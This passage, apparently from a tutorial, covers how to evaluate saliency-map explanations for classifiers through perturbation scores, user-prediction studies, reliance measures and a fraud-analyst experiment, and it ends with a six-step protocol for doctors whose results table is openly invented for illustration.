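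These tests also share the weakness that altered pictures tend to be unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the training data. No existing fill they tested, including realistic material from an image generator, both removed information and kept the pictures close to the training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that tests of this kind often distinguish poorly between real attribution maps and random ones.

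Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that these scores can be statistically unreliable for individual maps, and that the different scores they examined did not measure the same thing. A designer should therefore average over many pictures and include random maps with similarly shaped regions. The designer should also try at least two fills and two region sizes, because a conclusion that holds only for black squares of one size is not very useful.

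Møller and colleagues train an explanation method to maximise the insertion score directly. This is a reasonable way to get faithful maps if the score is sound, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful. Their method also passed a randomisation test and did well on other measures, and those results are more informative than its insertion score.

### Predicting what the model will do

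A useful way to test simulatability is to describe a change to the input and ask people whether the output will change, because this tests the beliefs that a misleading explanation distorts.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether saliency maps helped people with machine-learning experience predict the behavior of a model that detected buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples, then predicted whether blurring a large part of each of 12 new pictures would change the model's answer. People without maps were right 56.9% of the time. The six groups with maps scored between 54.2% and 68.1%, and none differed significantly from the group without maps, even though two of the six saw artificial maps that the researchers had designed to reveal the correct prediction.

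The study was small, with margins of error of 10 to 12 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Participants' written answers are more worrying. When the model had found no bus or train, blurring the picture didn't change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw real saliency maps. Some of the people who saw real maps offered elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

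The position of a map's highlights can give away the output, as a Trojan explanation does. People could then predict the output without learning anything about the model, so Im and colleagues showed some groups maps only for the examples those groups studied. The designer can at least withhold the map for the altered picture.

### Do mathematical scores predict what users learn?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so a mathematical score that could replace it would be convenient. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) examined whether a score could do so, using 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from one of three methods: LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive gradients and tends to highlight edges. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three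 pictures with maps, estimated how accurate the classifier was for that kind, and predicted which of six more pictures it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
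| Best on mathematical scores | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than LIME or Guided Backpropagation and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but Guided Backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. A designer who relied on those scores would probably have picked the wrong method for this task, and the questionnaire would have given them no reason to prefer any of the three. The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods helped.

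Kares and colleagues also checked whether users made better estimates for pictures whose maps had better scores. Of 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of those a better score went with worse estimates. Only the deletion score and the share of attribution inside the object's box had all their significant associations in the expected direction. Even this is weak evidence, because all participants saw the same 12 kinds of object and the analysis didn't allow for some being harder to judge than others. These results give designers no good reason to skip testing with users.

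### Following and overruling the model

Someone who gives the same answer as a model may have followed it, or may have reached that answer alone. To tell the difference, the designer can ask for the person's answer first, then show the model's answer and ask again. Only cases where the two initially disagree count:

$$\text{follows when right} = \frac{\text{switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{disagreements where the model is right}}$$

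$$\text{overrules when wrong} = \frac{\text{rejections of the model's wrong answer}}{\text{disagreements where the model is wrong}}$$

The designer needs to measure both how often users accept the model's correct answers and how often they reject its wrong ones, because a very persuasive explanation would raise the first rate and lower the second. Both rates still weight all mistakes equally, although mistakes at work are rarely equally serious.

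A study of online fraud shows how much a realistic test can matter. In an earlier experiment, three professional analysts judged purchases, half of them fraudulent, with help from a model that estimated the risk of fraud. Explanations seemed to make the analysts more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to their real work. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague.

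The researchers measured the money lost to mistakes as well as the number of mistakes. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its value. Blocking a legitimate one counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, to reflect the chance of losing the sale and the customer. The analysts judged 500 purchases with each kind of support.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
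|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| With LIME explanations | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The risk score made analysts faster and more accurate but didn't clearly save money. Adding real explanations did not significantly improve revenue or accuracy, and two of the three kinds slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Random and irrelevant explanations led to similar decisions.

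Yet analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the risk score alone, so a questionnaire would have made the real explanations look useful. Practice probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because analysts were less confident with the random and irrelevant explanations, which came last.

Amarasinghe and colleagues' study had only three analysts, although they were all that were available for this work. It also changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't show which change removed the apparent benefit. The change of measure can't be the whole reason, because ordinary accuracy didn't improve significantly either.

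### A protocol for comparing designs

Suppose a designer has a new version of the lump classifier that depends on the lump in most scans and on the surrounding tissue in some. The original map shows this correctly. A redesigned map always highlights the lump, with a neat outline. The designer can compare the two in six steps:

1. Choose 48 scans, 12 for each combination of expected focus (the lump) or unexpected focus (the tissue) and right or wrong output. Use the original map to sort them, after checking by replacement that it is correct.
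2. Prepare one realistic change for each scan, such as "Healthy tissue replaces the area to the left of the lump", and run the classifier on the result. Choose the changes so that half of them alter the answer in each combination. Guessing will then be right 50% of the time.
3. Assign doctors at random to see no explanation, the original map or the redesigned one. If there are enough doctors, add a group that sees random highlights, as in the fraud study.
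4. Show each doctor the scan, the classifier's answer and any explanation for their group. Describe the change and ask whether the answer would stay the same, without showing a map of the altered scan.
5. Use other scans, in the proportions doctors meet at work, to measure reliance. Doctors decide, see the classifier's answer and any explanation, and decide again.
6. Ask how satisfied they were with the explanation.

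The table gives invented results for 20 doctors in each group.

| Measure | No explanation | Original map | Redesigned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Highlighted area inside the lump | – | 55% | 98% |
| Fall in probability after replacing the highlighted area, unexpected focus | – | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Correct predictions: expected focus, right output | 62% | 74% | 78% |
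| Correct predictions: expected focus, wrong output | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| Correct predictions: unexpected focus, right output | 45% | 68% | 36% |
| Correct predictions: unexpected focus, wrong output | 44% | 66% | 34% |
| Follows when the classifier is right | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Overrules when the classifier is wrong | 70% | 76% | 48% |

### Reading the results

Doctors prefer the redesigned map, and it matches their expectations much better. When the classifier focuses where they expect, they also predict its output slightly better with the redesigned map. This improvement could be due to chance, because each percentage comes from 240 answers, which would give a difference between two groups a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points.

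When the focus is unexpected, correct predictions fall from 68% to 36% and from 66% to 34%, drops far too large to be due to chance. Doctors with the redesigned map also do worse than those with no explanation, and worse than the roughly 50% they would get by guessing. Accuracy below chance means they have learned something false from the map, in this case that the answer depends on the lump. The redesigned map therefore misrepresents the classifier.

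An overall average could hide this. Suppose that in ordinary use, 80% of scans have an expected focus and a right output, 5% an expected focus and a wrong output, 10% an unexpected focus and a right output, and 5% an unexpected focus and a wrong output. Weighting the predictions accordingly gives

$$0.80 \times 74\% + 0.05 \times 70\% + 0.10 \times 68\% + 0.05 \times 66\% = 72.8\%$$

for the original map and 71.3% for the redesigned one. A designer who saw only these two figures would probably choose the one doctors liked more.

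The reliance results support the same conclusion. Doctors with the redesigned map follow the classifier more often, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 disagreements where the classifier is right half the time, they correct 35 of their own mistakes but abandon 26 right answers, a net gain of 9 correct answers. The net gain is 16 with the original map and 10 with no explanation. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the designer should also count the two separately.

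The designer should reject the redesigned map, although its neat outline may be worth trying on the original. If its scores for unexpected focus had been around 45%, as with no explanation, the map would have left doctors' false beliefs about the classifier in place without making them worse. Adding the missing information might then be enough to fix it.
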